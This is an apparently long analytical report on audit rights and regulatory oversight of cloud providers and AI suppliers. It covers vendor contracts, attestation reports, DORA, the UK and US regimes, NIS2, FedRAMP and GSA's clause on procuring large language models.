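Suppose the hospital negotiates access to the vendor's records, systems and staff within two days of an accident. The vendor opens everything it has, and the auditor finds that the assistant's advice changed after the developer updated its model. The auditor now needs the developer's test results, but the hospital has no contract with the developer, and the vendor accepted the developer's standard terms, which allow audits only of data protection. If the developer is OpenAI, even the results of such an audit are OpenAI's confidential information, so the vendor may need permission to show them to the hospital.

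The vendor may not have a contract with the developer either. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, a customer who uses its Claude models through another company's platform is bound by that platform's terms. The developer also relies on other companies. StackPosture (2026), a tracker of suppliers' security credentials, counted 18 sub-processors (companies that may handle customers' personal data) on Anthropic's list in June 2026, including Google Cloud, AWS and Azure.

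The GDPR requires a processor to impose the same data-protection duties on its sub-processors, but this does not necessarily let the hospital inspect them itself. *11. Inspection and audit*, a clause from the eye-screening software company RetinaLyze, has customers inspect the company's sub-processors "as a rule" through RetinaLyze. Under such a clause, the hospital would rely on its vendor to ask the right questions of a much larger company that the vendor cannot easily replace.

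The *DORA Addendum* from the translation company DeepL offers financial customers one audit of DeepL a year, including on-site inspection. It gives them no direct audit rights over DeepL's sub-processors, because those companies are not parties to the contract. DeepL could solve this with flow-down clauses, which would require its sub-processors to accept customer audits, so the obstacle is probably that a small buyer cannot make a large cloud firm agree to them.

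*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) requires subcontractors that support a critical function to give the financial firm and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the main provider does. The main provider must also notify the firm of any material change of subcontractor and wait until the firm approves it or the notice period ends without an objection. In AWS's sovereign cloud, by contrast, a customer that dislikes a new sub-processor can leave, stop using the service concerned or move its data to another region.

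*RTS (EU) 2025/532*, a guide to the regulation by the company Bauer Group, reports that the Commission rejected a stricter first draft in January 2025 because an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors exceeded the legal mandate. The final version omits that article, but firms must still check before signing that nothing will obstruct their audit rights.

Suppliers can avoid these duties if their service does not support a critical function. DeepL generally assumes that its service does not, but tells customers to assess this themselves. CodeRabbit uses AI to review software code, and its *DORA Addendum* has customers acknowledge that the service does not directly support any critical function. Both companies may be right about most customers, but DORA requires the financial firm to make this judgement. A bank that used either service in a critical process would need a different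 contract.

Restrictions on audits are sometimes passed down to a cloud customer's own clients more reliably than audit rights are. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, runs some services on AWS. FIS's *AWS Terms* pass AWS's conditions for a regulator's data-centre visit on to FIS's clients. The regulator may not see information related to other AWS customers, including operational metrics and audit test documents, or handle equipment in any way that AWS, at its sole discretion, considers risky. The client pays whatever AWS charges for the visit.

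### What an attestation report covers

The company that an attestation report covers normally chooses and pays the examiner, and defines which services and sites the examination includes.

| Report or certificate | Question it answers | What the examiner looks at | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Were the company's controls suitably designed on a given date? | The company's description of its system and evidence of how the controls should work | Whether anyone followed them afterwards |
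| SOC 2 Type 2 | Did the controls also work over a period, often 6 to 12 months? | Samples of records from the period | Services outside the description, and suppliers' controls |
| ISO 27001 | Does the company manage its information security risks systematically? | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and sample records, with yearly follow-ups over three years | Anything outside the chosen scope |
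| ISO 42001 | Does the company manage its AI risks systematically? | Policies, responsibilities, assessments of AI's impact and sample records | Whether a particular model gives safe answers |

SOC 2 examinations use criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every examination must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. In a Type 2 examination, an auditor might sample 25 of the 400 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts on time. Type 2 is therefore much better evidence than Type 1, but the sample can still miss an error that affects only a few accounts.

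The triage vendor could hold a clean SOC 2 report that covers little about its suppliers. The standard lets a company "carve out" a supplier, so the auditor assumes the supplier's controls work and does not test them. The hospital would then also need reports from the developer and the compute provider. It might get them, but only on the suppliers' terms. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, for example, requires customers to accept OpenAI's confidentiality conditions before they can see OpenAI's material.

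Audit documents also vary in detail. A full SOC 2 report lists the auditor's tests and results, including failures, whereas an ISO certificate mainly records that the company passed. OpenAI's *Security Measures* promise customers only "summary details" of its yearly outside audit on request. AWS's *ISO 27018 certification*, which concerns personal data in public clouds, defines its scope by reference to AWS's own manual, so a reader who has only the certificate cannot tell exactly what the certifier examined.

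Audit reports also go out of date. AWS's *Compliance FAQs* explain that the company issues SOC reports several times a year, each covering 12 months, to avoid gaps. This works well for door locks and access rights, which change slowly, but a developer can replace a hosted model between two reports without breaching any control that the auditor tested.

ISO 42001 comes closest to the hospital's concern. StackPosture lists Anthropic as holding it, along with ISO 27001 and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. A certifier would check whether the company assesses the effects of its AI systems and assigns someone to deal with the risks. It would not test the model on diabetic emergencies, so a company with a sound process for managing risk could meet the standard and still sell a poor triage assistant.

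### Are thousands of inspections the alternative?

Providers argue that they cannot let every customer inspect. If 1,000 customers each used a right to inspect once a year, a provider would host about four inspections every working day, mostly to check the same locks and logs. Each inspection would also pose a risk to other customers, which is the reason AWS gives for refusing data-centre tours. In comments to the European Central Bank, AWS raised the issue of this shared, or "multi-tenant", environment and asked for clearer guidance that reflects how cloud services work.

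The argument against separate inspections of shared equipment is sound, and DORA's "alternative assurance levels" partly reflect it. But it does not show that the provider should choose the auditor or that customers should see only a summary.

In a pooled audit, several customers inspect a provider together. They set the scope themselves, appoint a joint team of their own staff or an outside firm, and share the findings and the cost. The provider hosts one inspection instead of one for each customer. EU rules expressly allow financial firms to do this, and firms that want to rely on a provider's reports must keep a contractual right to both individual and pooled audits.

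AWS favours pooling threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists attack live systems as a real intruder would. It says pooling avoids duplicated work and reduces the risk to customers. AWS also suggests that regulators should share information about any vulnerabilities only among themselves, which could leave the customers who took part without the details.

Pooling could help hospitals too, because thirty customers can bargain for terms that one cannot. If they shared an AAL-1 audit, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of its cost. They would still need to agree on common questions and find a developer willing to be audited. A joint audit also would not cover how each hospital had set up its own software.

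### The allegations against Delve

The case for relying on reports depends on the reports being true. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up Delve of faking them. The company sold software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials quickly. DeepDelver alleged that Delve produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms approved them without proper checks.

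The accusations draw on draft reports that leaked in late 2025 through a public spreadsheet. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found pre-written conclusions. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could include SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Captain Compliance sells compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

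Delve disputes the claims. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company says the documents resemble one another because they use standard industry templates. Templates could easily explain identical descriptions of a password policy, but not an auditor's test results that existed before the auditor had tested anything, if the leaked drafts are genuine and show that. The article also names three clients that announced moves to rival platforms.

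The case does not show how often attestation reports are false, and it is weak evidence against the reports of a company like AWS, which has far more to lose and whose reports have many expert readers. It matters more for small suppliers such as the triage vendor, which need a certificate quickly to win their first large customers. Clarence Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, a firm that helps companies assess their suppliers, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the allegations expose a gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier.

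A hospital that accepted a false report could also face legal consequences. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and regulatory exposure. The hospital can reduce the risk by checking the auditor's credentials and reading the test results, much as DORA requires of banks. These checks might expose an incompetent auditor, but they would not distinguish well-made false evidence from real evidence. To do that, the hospital would have to compare a sample of the report's tests with the vendor's original records, which it has no right to see if its contract offers only the report.

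## Which regulators can inspect a cloud provider directly?

Some regulators can demand a cloud provider's original records regardless of its contracts. Most of these regulators are financial supervisors, who may examine a provider because banks rely on it. In the EU, national cybersecurity authorities can also inspect cloud and data-centre operators, whoever their customers are. Lawmakers wrote these powers mainly to keep services secure and running, so the powers only partly cover how an AI model behaves.

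### Why supervisors moved from banks to their suppliers

European supervisors traditionally examined the bank and left it to check its suppliers. The preamble to DORA (official text on EUR-Lex) explains why this no longer seemed enough. Banks often struggled to negotiate contract terms that let them meet their regulatory duties, or to enforce the audit rights they already had. Supervisors also had few tools for seeing how many firms relied on the same suppliers, so they could find the contracts of ten banks adequate without noticing that the failure of one cloud provider would stop all ten from operating.

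Incident reports support part of this reasoning. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a failure at a third party, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. The 29% counts third parties of every size, so it is evidence that suppliers matter but little evidence that firms depend on the same few. A cloud infrastructure failure in October 2025 is better evidence of that dependence. It affected numerous financial firms and exposed the UK sector's reliance on a few providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

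If every national authority in the EU inspected AWS separately, each would see only part of AWS's operations, and the company would answer the same questions many times. Partly for this reason, DORA gives each critical provider a single lead overseer.

### How the EU chose 19 providers

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and financial markets, use these registers to find suppliers that many firms share.

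The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) then apply a two-step test, which EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* summarises. A provider must first meet numerical thresholds. The ESAs then judge how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They also count indirect reliance, such as when a bank has no contract with AWS but uses payment software that runs on it.

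A provider has six weeks to contest an assessment that it is critical before the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) decide whether to designate it. The ESAs designated the first 19 critical third-party providers on 18 November 2025. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, as well as data-centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, and the financial data company Bloomberg. No company that mainly develops AI models is on it. A company that is not on the list may apply to be designated, for a fee of €50,000 according to the European Banking Authority's *DORA oversight* page.

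The ESAs must update the list every year, but no second list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Libnanews' *Banks*, which reports on the priorities the European Central Bank (ECB) published on 19 November 2026, mentions only the first list.

### What an EU overseer can demand

A provider's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities supervises the customers with the largest combined assets. Banks hold most of the assets, so this will usually be the European Banking Authority. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the Banking Authority leads for all 19 providers, although the three authorities run the work through a joint directorate.

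Each provider has its own joint examination team, with staff from the ESAs and from national supervisors. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* predicted that the ESAs would start supervision in 2026 with about 30 supervisors. That is fewer than two per provider, so the teams probably depend heavily on staff lent by national authorities.

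Every year the overseer draws up a plan for each provider and sends it a draft. The provider has 15 days to explain how the plan would affect customers outside finance, such as hospitals. The overseer can then gather evidence in three ways:

- **Information requests.** The overseer can ask informally, in which case the provider may decline but must not mislead. It can also issue a formal decision, which the provider must obey. Requests can cover contracts, security audit reports, incident reports and details of subcontractors.
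- **Investigations.** The team can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives and record their answers, and request records of telephone and data traffic. It can interview anyone else who agrees.
- **Inspections.** The team can enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. It normally gives reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced if a warning would defeat the purpose.

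These powers go well beyond a typical customer's. AWS could not lawfully refuse an inspection in the EU that the overseer had ordered by formal decision. An examiner could also compare an attestation report with the records behind it. However, DORA lets the overseer take the provider's certificates and audit reports into account, and a small team with 19 large companies to cover may often rely on them.

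### What it can only recommend

The overseer sends the provider its recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection. These may concern software updates, encryption or the terms on which the provider serves banks. The overseer can also recommend that a provider drop a planned subcontractor outside the EU if the arrangement involves a bank's critical functions and seriously threatens financial stability.

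The overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a provider's average daily worldwide turnover if the provider withholds documents, blocks an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about earlier recommendations. The provider can reject a recommendation without incurring this penalty, but it has 60 days to either accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. If it does neither, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer will normally name it publicly.

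National supervisors then tell banks about the risks that the overseer found, and banks must take these into account. As a last resort, supervisors can order a bank to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

The threat of ordering banks to leave a provider is probably weaker than it looks. The ESAs designate a provider partly because banks would struggle to replace it. Supervisors must consider whether leaving would disrupt a bank's operations, and must give the bank time to move. Ordering hundreds of banks off AWS could cause the kind of disruption that oversight is meant to prevent. Bad publicity and questions from large customers seem more likely to change a provider's mind.

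### Providers outside the EU

Much of the evidence about an American cloud company may be in the United States, and DORA does not require providers to keep data in the EU. However, banks may use a designated foreign provider only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, which gives the overseer a company to question and penalise. For the first 19 designations, this period ended in November 2026.

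The overseer can inspect a provider abroad only if the provider consents and the foreign country's authorities do not object. It has fewer powers there. It can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview willing staff, but it cannot summon representatives, request traffic records or seal anything. If it cannot inspect, it must work from the documents it has, explain what it could not check, and allow for this in its recommendations.

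Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about this arrangement soon after the first designations. The list includes some providers' EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over the cloud companies could still be limited. The doubts seem reasonable, because an overseer can compel an Irish subsidiary to hand over its own contracts but needs the company's agreement to visit the engineers in Seattle who decide when to release an update.

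### The first year of oversight

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) began their examination work in 2026. That year, according to their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), they asked the relevant critical providers how they identified risks from frontier AI and what they had done about them. They used the answers to set priorities for 2027.

They do not appear to have published the findings of any completed on-site inspection by early December 2026. They may still have completed some, because DORA requires them to publish penalties and unjustified refusals but not ordinary recommendations. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge whether the examinations find much.

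The ECB continues to address the problem through the banks. Its priorities for 2027–29 include a targeted review of how far banks depend on cloud providers, and more inspections of how banks manage their suppliers. In the review, the ECB will assess whether a bank could keep its critical functions going if a provider stopped serving it.

### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies to designate, usually on the recommendation of financial regulators. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The first designations came on 13 July 2026, when AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under the joint oversight of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

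The Treasury has since added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment technology and payments. Wraight (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, that this brought the total to nine. The government expects the number to remain small, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

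Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, as Verdict reported. The regulators can gather information and commission reports from outside experts. They can also make and enforce rules specifically for these companies, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The main difference from DORA is that a UK regulator can turn its advice into a binding rule, while an EU overseer has to persuade the provider or work through its customers.

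The UK and EU lists name the same legal entities for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and UK regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding to coordinate oversight and share information. Under both systems, the bank remains responsible for choosing and monitoring its suppliers.

### The older American power

American bank regulators have had the power to inspect providers directly for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and similar services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The power belongs to the bank's own regulator, which may be the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

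A bank regulator can inspect a supplier once a supervised bank uses it for a covered service, even if no one has designated the supplier beforehand. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had examined an AWS facility in Virginia.

The Act can apply to a small supplier that would never appear on a European list. But its coverage depends on which services banks buy, and it does not provide for a central assessment of which suppliers the whole financial system relies on.

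### Cybersecurity inspectors

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, applies to cloud and data-centre operators even if they have no financial customers. Large operators of both kinds are "essential entities", and Article 32 requires each member state to let its authorities inspect their sites, make random checks, scan their systems for weaknesses and demand documents. Authorities can also require regular or targeted security audits by an independent body, and order an extra audit after a serious incident.

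EU regulators can inspect large cloud providers without waiting for something to go wrong, and they can issue binding instructions to fix what they find. Medium-sized providers face lighter supervision, which generally starts only when there is evidence of a breach. A provider normally answers to the regulator in the country where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions. If a French hospital uses a provider run from Ireland, the Irish authority would take the lead.

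DORA's oversight complements NIS2. DORA's preamble (European Parliament and Council, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, 2022) notes that the EU has no digital oversight authority covering every sector.

| Power | Who may examine the provider | What triggers it | What they can do | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Lead overseer with a joint examination team | Designation by the ESAs | Demand records, summon representatives, enter and seal premises; visits outside the EU need consent | Access to evidence and progress reports; other changes are recommendations |
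| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | Designation by the Treasury | Demand information, commission expert reports, assess resilience | Compliance with binding rules |
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | The bank's federal regulator | A supervised bank uses the company for a covered service | Examine the service as if the bank performed it on its own premises | Orders needed to carry out the Act |
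| NIS2, Article 32 (EU) | National cybersecurity authority | The company is a large cloud or data-centre operator | Inspect sites, make random checks, require audits, scan systems, demand documents | Binding instructions to correct failings |

Only NIS2 offers much to the hospital with the triage assistant, and only if the hospital is in the EU. An inspector could check whether the compute provider protects the servers that hold the nurse's notes, but the directive does not entitle the hospital to order an inspection or read the results.

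### Do these powers reach an AI model?

Suppose a bank uses a language model on Microsoft's cloud to decide which payments to hold as suspected fraud. If the model is unavailable for a day, payments may stop, and both the EU and UK systems cover the failure. It is less clear whether they cover an update that leaves the model available but makes it hold twice as many legitimate payments.

DORA gives an EU overseer some grounds to investigate the update. Its definition of a technology service covers "digital and data services" provided on an ongoing basis, which easily includes a hosted model. The overseer must assess the "quality" of services as well as their security and availability, and examine how the provider tests its systems. It could therefore ask whether Microsoft tested the update, warned the bank and kept the old version available.

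It would have more trouble objecting to the model's decisions. DORA defines technology risk as anything that could compromise the security of network and information systems and so cause harm. A secure, reliable model that makes poor decisions does not obviously fit that definition. If the model held payments from one ethnic group more often than from others, the bank's own supervisor would be better placed to act, but it would be questioning the bank about a model the bank did not build.

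If Microsoft hosts a model from another developer, the overseer can demand Microsoft's contract and documents relating to that developer, but it can inspect only Microsoft. If the bank buys directly from a developer that the ESAs have not designated, the model has no lead overseer. The ESAs could designate an AI developer under the current definition if they found that enough important financial firms rely on it for critical functions and could not easily replace it.

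UK oversight is narrower. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits this oversight to the resilience of the services that designated companies provide to financial firms. A model that stays available but gives bad answers would probably fall outside its scope, unless the errors threatened the continuity of an important service.

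The American law may reach further, because it lets examiners treat the supplier's work as the bank's own. If they can ask a bank how it tested its own fraud model, they could plausibly ask a supplier the same about a hosted one. The supplier could argue that the law does not cover general-purpose models. But scoring payments for fraud looks close to statistical work, which the law does cover, so the examiners would have a reasonable case.

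Supervisors' recent statements are mostly about a different danger, that of criminals using AI to attack banks and their suppliers. In July 2026 the ESAs backed a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, about models that can find and exploit software weaknesses very quickly. British authorities issued a similar statement. *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (Esposito, 2026) summarises their concern that frontier AI lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

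After the warning, the ESAs suggested that financial firms list the AI components in their technology, map their dependence on outside suppliers, check security standards along the whole supply chain and set limits on the cyber risk from their own use of frontier models. This advice creates no new legal duties for AI developers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains, but developers can expect banks to ask harder questions and seek stricter contract terms.

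The European Supervisory Authorities will question critical providers directly about AI in 2027. They have begun adding AI-related risks to their examination method and plan to assess how well providers could withstand attacks that use AI. An examiner following that plan would ask Microsoft whether an AI-assisted intruder could shut down a bank's fraud model, but might not check how often the model is wrong.

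## Must a government's cloud and AI contractors meet the agency's own standards?

In the United States, a contractor that runs a computer system for a federal agency must protect it much as the agency would. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for securing the systems the agency runs and those contractors run for it. That duty covers only security. Contractors' duties over how well an AI model performs are newer and weaker.

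If the hospital with the triage assistant belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a federal agency, the VA stays responsible under FISMA for the nurse's notes after they move to a compute provider's servers. It cannot send inspectors to every supplier, so it relies on published standards, outside assessors and contract terms. Which of these apply depends on who owns the system and what it is for.

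### Which list of controls applies

Agencies choose their controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 safeguards, such as keeping access logs, testing backups and closing the accounts of people who leave. An agency first rates how much harm a breach or outage would do. It starts from 149 controls for a low-impact system, 287 for a moderate one or 370 for a high one, and adjusts them to suit the system. A contractor that runs the system for the agency works from the same catalogue.

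A shorter list of requirements applies to a contractor's own systems, such as an engineering firm's office network that holds an agency's unpublished drawings. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, in the revision that defence contracts use, has 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on such systems. NIST derived them from the moderate set of controls in 800-53, leaving out those that only a government body would need and those that do not mainly protect confidentiality. The list suits a firm that only stores an agency's files, but it would be a poor standard for a service that a hospital depends on, because few of the requirements concern keeping the service running.

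Defence contractors used to vouch for their own compliance with 800-171. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks for some of them. At Level 1, for the least sensitive information, a company checks itself against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements in 800-171. Some Level 2 contracts allow a self-assessment, and others require a three-year certificate from an accredited assessment firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and the department's staff do the assessment.

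The Defense Department began writing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025 and scheduled outside certification to become a regular condition for Level 2 work a year later. DARS's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a department memo, also directs contracting officers to use revised rules on information security and supply chains in place of the codified text.

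A CMMC certificate covers the contractor's own network. If the contractor stores the department's sensitive information with an outside cloud provider, that provider has to meet the moderate standard of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), or an equivalent. FedRAMP is the government's system for approving cloud services.

| System | Standard | Who assesses it | Who pays the assessor | Who sees the file |
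|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's own, or one a contractor runs for it | NIST 800-53 | Agency staff or assessors the agency appoints | Agency | The agency and its inspector general |
| Cloud service sold to agencies | FedRAMP, which draws on 800-53 | Accredited firm that the provider chooses | Provider | FedRAMP staff, and agencies that use or are considering the service |
| Defence contractor's own, CMMC Level 2 | NIST 800-171 | The contractor, or an accredited firm it chooses | Contractor | The department sees the result; the contractor keeps the evidence |
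| Defence contractor's own, CMMC Level 3 | NIST 800-171 and 24 further requirements | Defense Department staff | Government | The department sees the result; the contractor keeps the evidence |

Cloud providers and defence contractors that need an outside certificate choose and pay the firm that checks them, as companies do for a SOC 2 report. Accrediting these firms reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Many other defence contractors only assess themselves. Under the Pentagon's CMMC programme, contractors must keep the assessment evidence for six years, along with a digital fingerprint that would show an investigator whether anyone had altered the files. A contractor that lies about its compliance also risks a fraud suit under the False Claims Act.

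### How one FedRAMP review serves many agencies

The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same cloud service, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under the traditional process, the provider writes a security plan that describes the service, defines its boundary and explains how it meets each security control. An accredited assessor then tests the controls and reports any failures, and the provider lists those it still has to fix. An official at an agency that wants the service reads these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

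FedRAMP's office, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), also reviews the package and adds the service to a public list. Other agencies can then rely on the same package. They still have to make their own decision, but the law requires them to presume the assessment is adequate. After approval, the provider submits vulnerability scans every month and pays for a new assessment every year.

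This gives agencies much more information than an ordinary cloud customer gets. The VA could read the security plan and the assessor's findings, while the hospital in earlier examples might see only a summary. But the process is slow and requires an agency willing to sponsor the provider. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that AI companies were selling to agencies through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud while they waited for their own approval. By October 2026 the government could buy Claude models in FedRAMP-authorised environments for sensitive unclassified work, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

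In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of FedRAMP. A provider shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators" instead of writing hundreds of pages about its controls. Where possible, it does this with automated checks whose results agencies' software can read. The provider does not need a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP tested the new process on low-impact services in 2025, began a pilot for moderate-impact services later that year, and planned to open it more widely in 2026.

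Automated checks should catch some problems that a yearly assessment misses, such as a storage folder that was open to the internet but closed before the assessor arrived. They are less suited to questions about people. The provider also builds many of the tools that produce the evidence, so an assessor has to check that those tools measure the right thing.

### The reviews of Microsoft's government cloud

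In July 2025 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. To meet government rules on who could handle the department's sensitive data, Microsoft used "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them. According to ProPublica, many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

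ProPublica reported the following month on a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department earlier in 2025. The plan described escorted access but did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign country. An assessor working from such a plan could confirm that only cleared staff held accounts and never learn who was composing the commands. An automated indicator could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

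Microsoft said that it had told the government about the escort arrangement and followed government requirements, and that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Within days of the first report, it stopped using teams in China to support the department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern in August 2025, called the arrangement a breach of trust, and ordered an outside audit and a separate departmental investigation. ProPublica's reports did not identify a security breach through the escorts, so the case is evidence of a gap in what reviewers knew, but not of harm.

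In March 2026, ProPublica also reported on the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work. FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking for a fuller account of how the service protected data as it moved between systems. In late 2024, an internal report concluded that the documents did not give reviewers confidence in the service's overall security. ProPublica also reported that assessors hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP privately that they could not get a complete picture. FedRAMP still authorised the service in December 2024, partly because many agencies were already using it.

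Microsoft stood by its products and the steps it had taken to meet FedRAMP's requirements. GSA answered that FedRAMP leaves agencies to decide whether a cloud is secure enough and gives them the information they need to do so. That describes the law fairly but is a weak defence of this approval, because the reviewers had complained that the information was missing. An agency that saw the service on the approved list could easily have assumed that someone had since obtained it.

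GCC High may still have been secure, since a lack of evidence does not prove a flaw. But a reviewer can lose the power to reject a service once many agencies depend on it, because rejection would disrupt the agencies' work, much as ordering banks off AWS would disrupt theirs.

### GSA's clause for language models

Neither FedRAMP nor a SOC 2 report covers the quality of a model's advice. But a 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies, including the VA, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency cannot do this well without information from its suppliers, and GSA has tried to secure some of it through a new contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001.

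GSA issued a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. It applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which it did not define, and banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. In the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, suppliers objected that the clause could cover ordinary software with a minor AI feature and that nobody could trace the national origin of every open-source part. GSA had planned to add the clause to its main purchasing contracts that spring but postponed this after suppliers asked for more time, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

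The second public version, of 17 June, covered only large language models that process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop and run, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Large suppliers still objected, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

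GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026. The text narrowed the clause again, to purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The triage assistant would meet both tests if the VA bought it through GSA, but a chatbot that a building contractor used to draft internal emails would not.

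### What the agency can read and test

The March draft required a contractor to provide, on request and in confidence, documents on how its AI system reaches decisions, how the company tested it, and what biases and limitations the company knows about. This covered only existing commercial documents, so a company that had never tested its model on triage did not have to do so. The final clause still lets agencies ask for some documents and test methods, as FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports.

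In June GSA added an exception for trade secrets. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the contractor need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA probably kept this exception, since its later changes to the clause's property terms mostly favoured contractors. The exception is broad because it lets a contractor withhold trade secrets altogether instead of showing them in confidence. A developer could argue that its detailed safety tests are trade secrets and send the VA little more than its published documentation.

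The agency's right to test is more valuable. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause lets the government run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The March draft allowed these tests at any time, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the June version kept the right. VA doctors could therefore write a hundred emergency cases, run them through the assistant with the vendor's instructions and filters in place, and repeat the test after every update.

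These would be black-box tests, so they would show that the assistant sends a diabetic patient home, but not why. The government would not have to reveal its questions or methods, but the contractor could still see the questions because the model runs on its supplier's machines. The clause treats questions the government submits as government data, which contractors may not use to train models without express permission. This is only a contractual ban, whereas a secure enclave would prevent the contractor from copying the questions.

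Agencies also get some record of how the assistant produced its answers. In March, GSA wanted summaries of each processing step, the reasons for choosing one model over another, and links to every source. The Coalition for Government Procurement replied that language models cannot reliably document their internal reasoning. The final version requires less. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the system must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail, but need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The VA might learn that the assistant consulted an outdated guideline, if the assistant had recorded that step.

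Privacy rules, however, limit what suppliers can see. The June version required logs that tracked processing without capturing the government's data, and controls that stopped suppliers' staff from viewing that data. This protects patients, but an engineer investigating the diabetic patient's case might see that a query arrived at nine in the evening without seeing what the nurse typed. The hospital's own records would then be essential. The Coalition for Government Procurement had complained of this problem in the March draft, which it said made suppliers responsible for a service they could hardly monitor.

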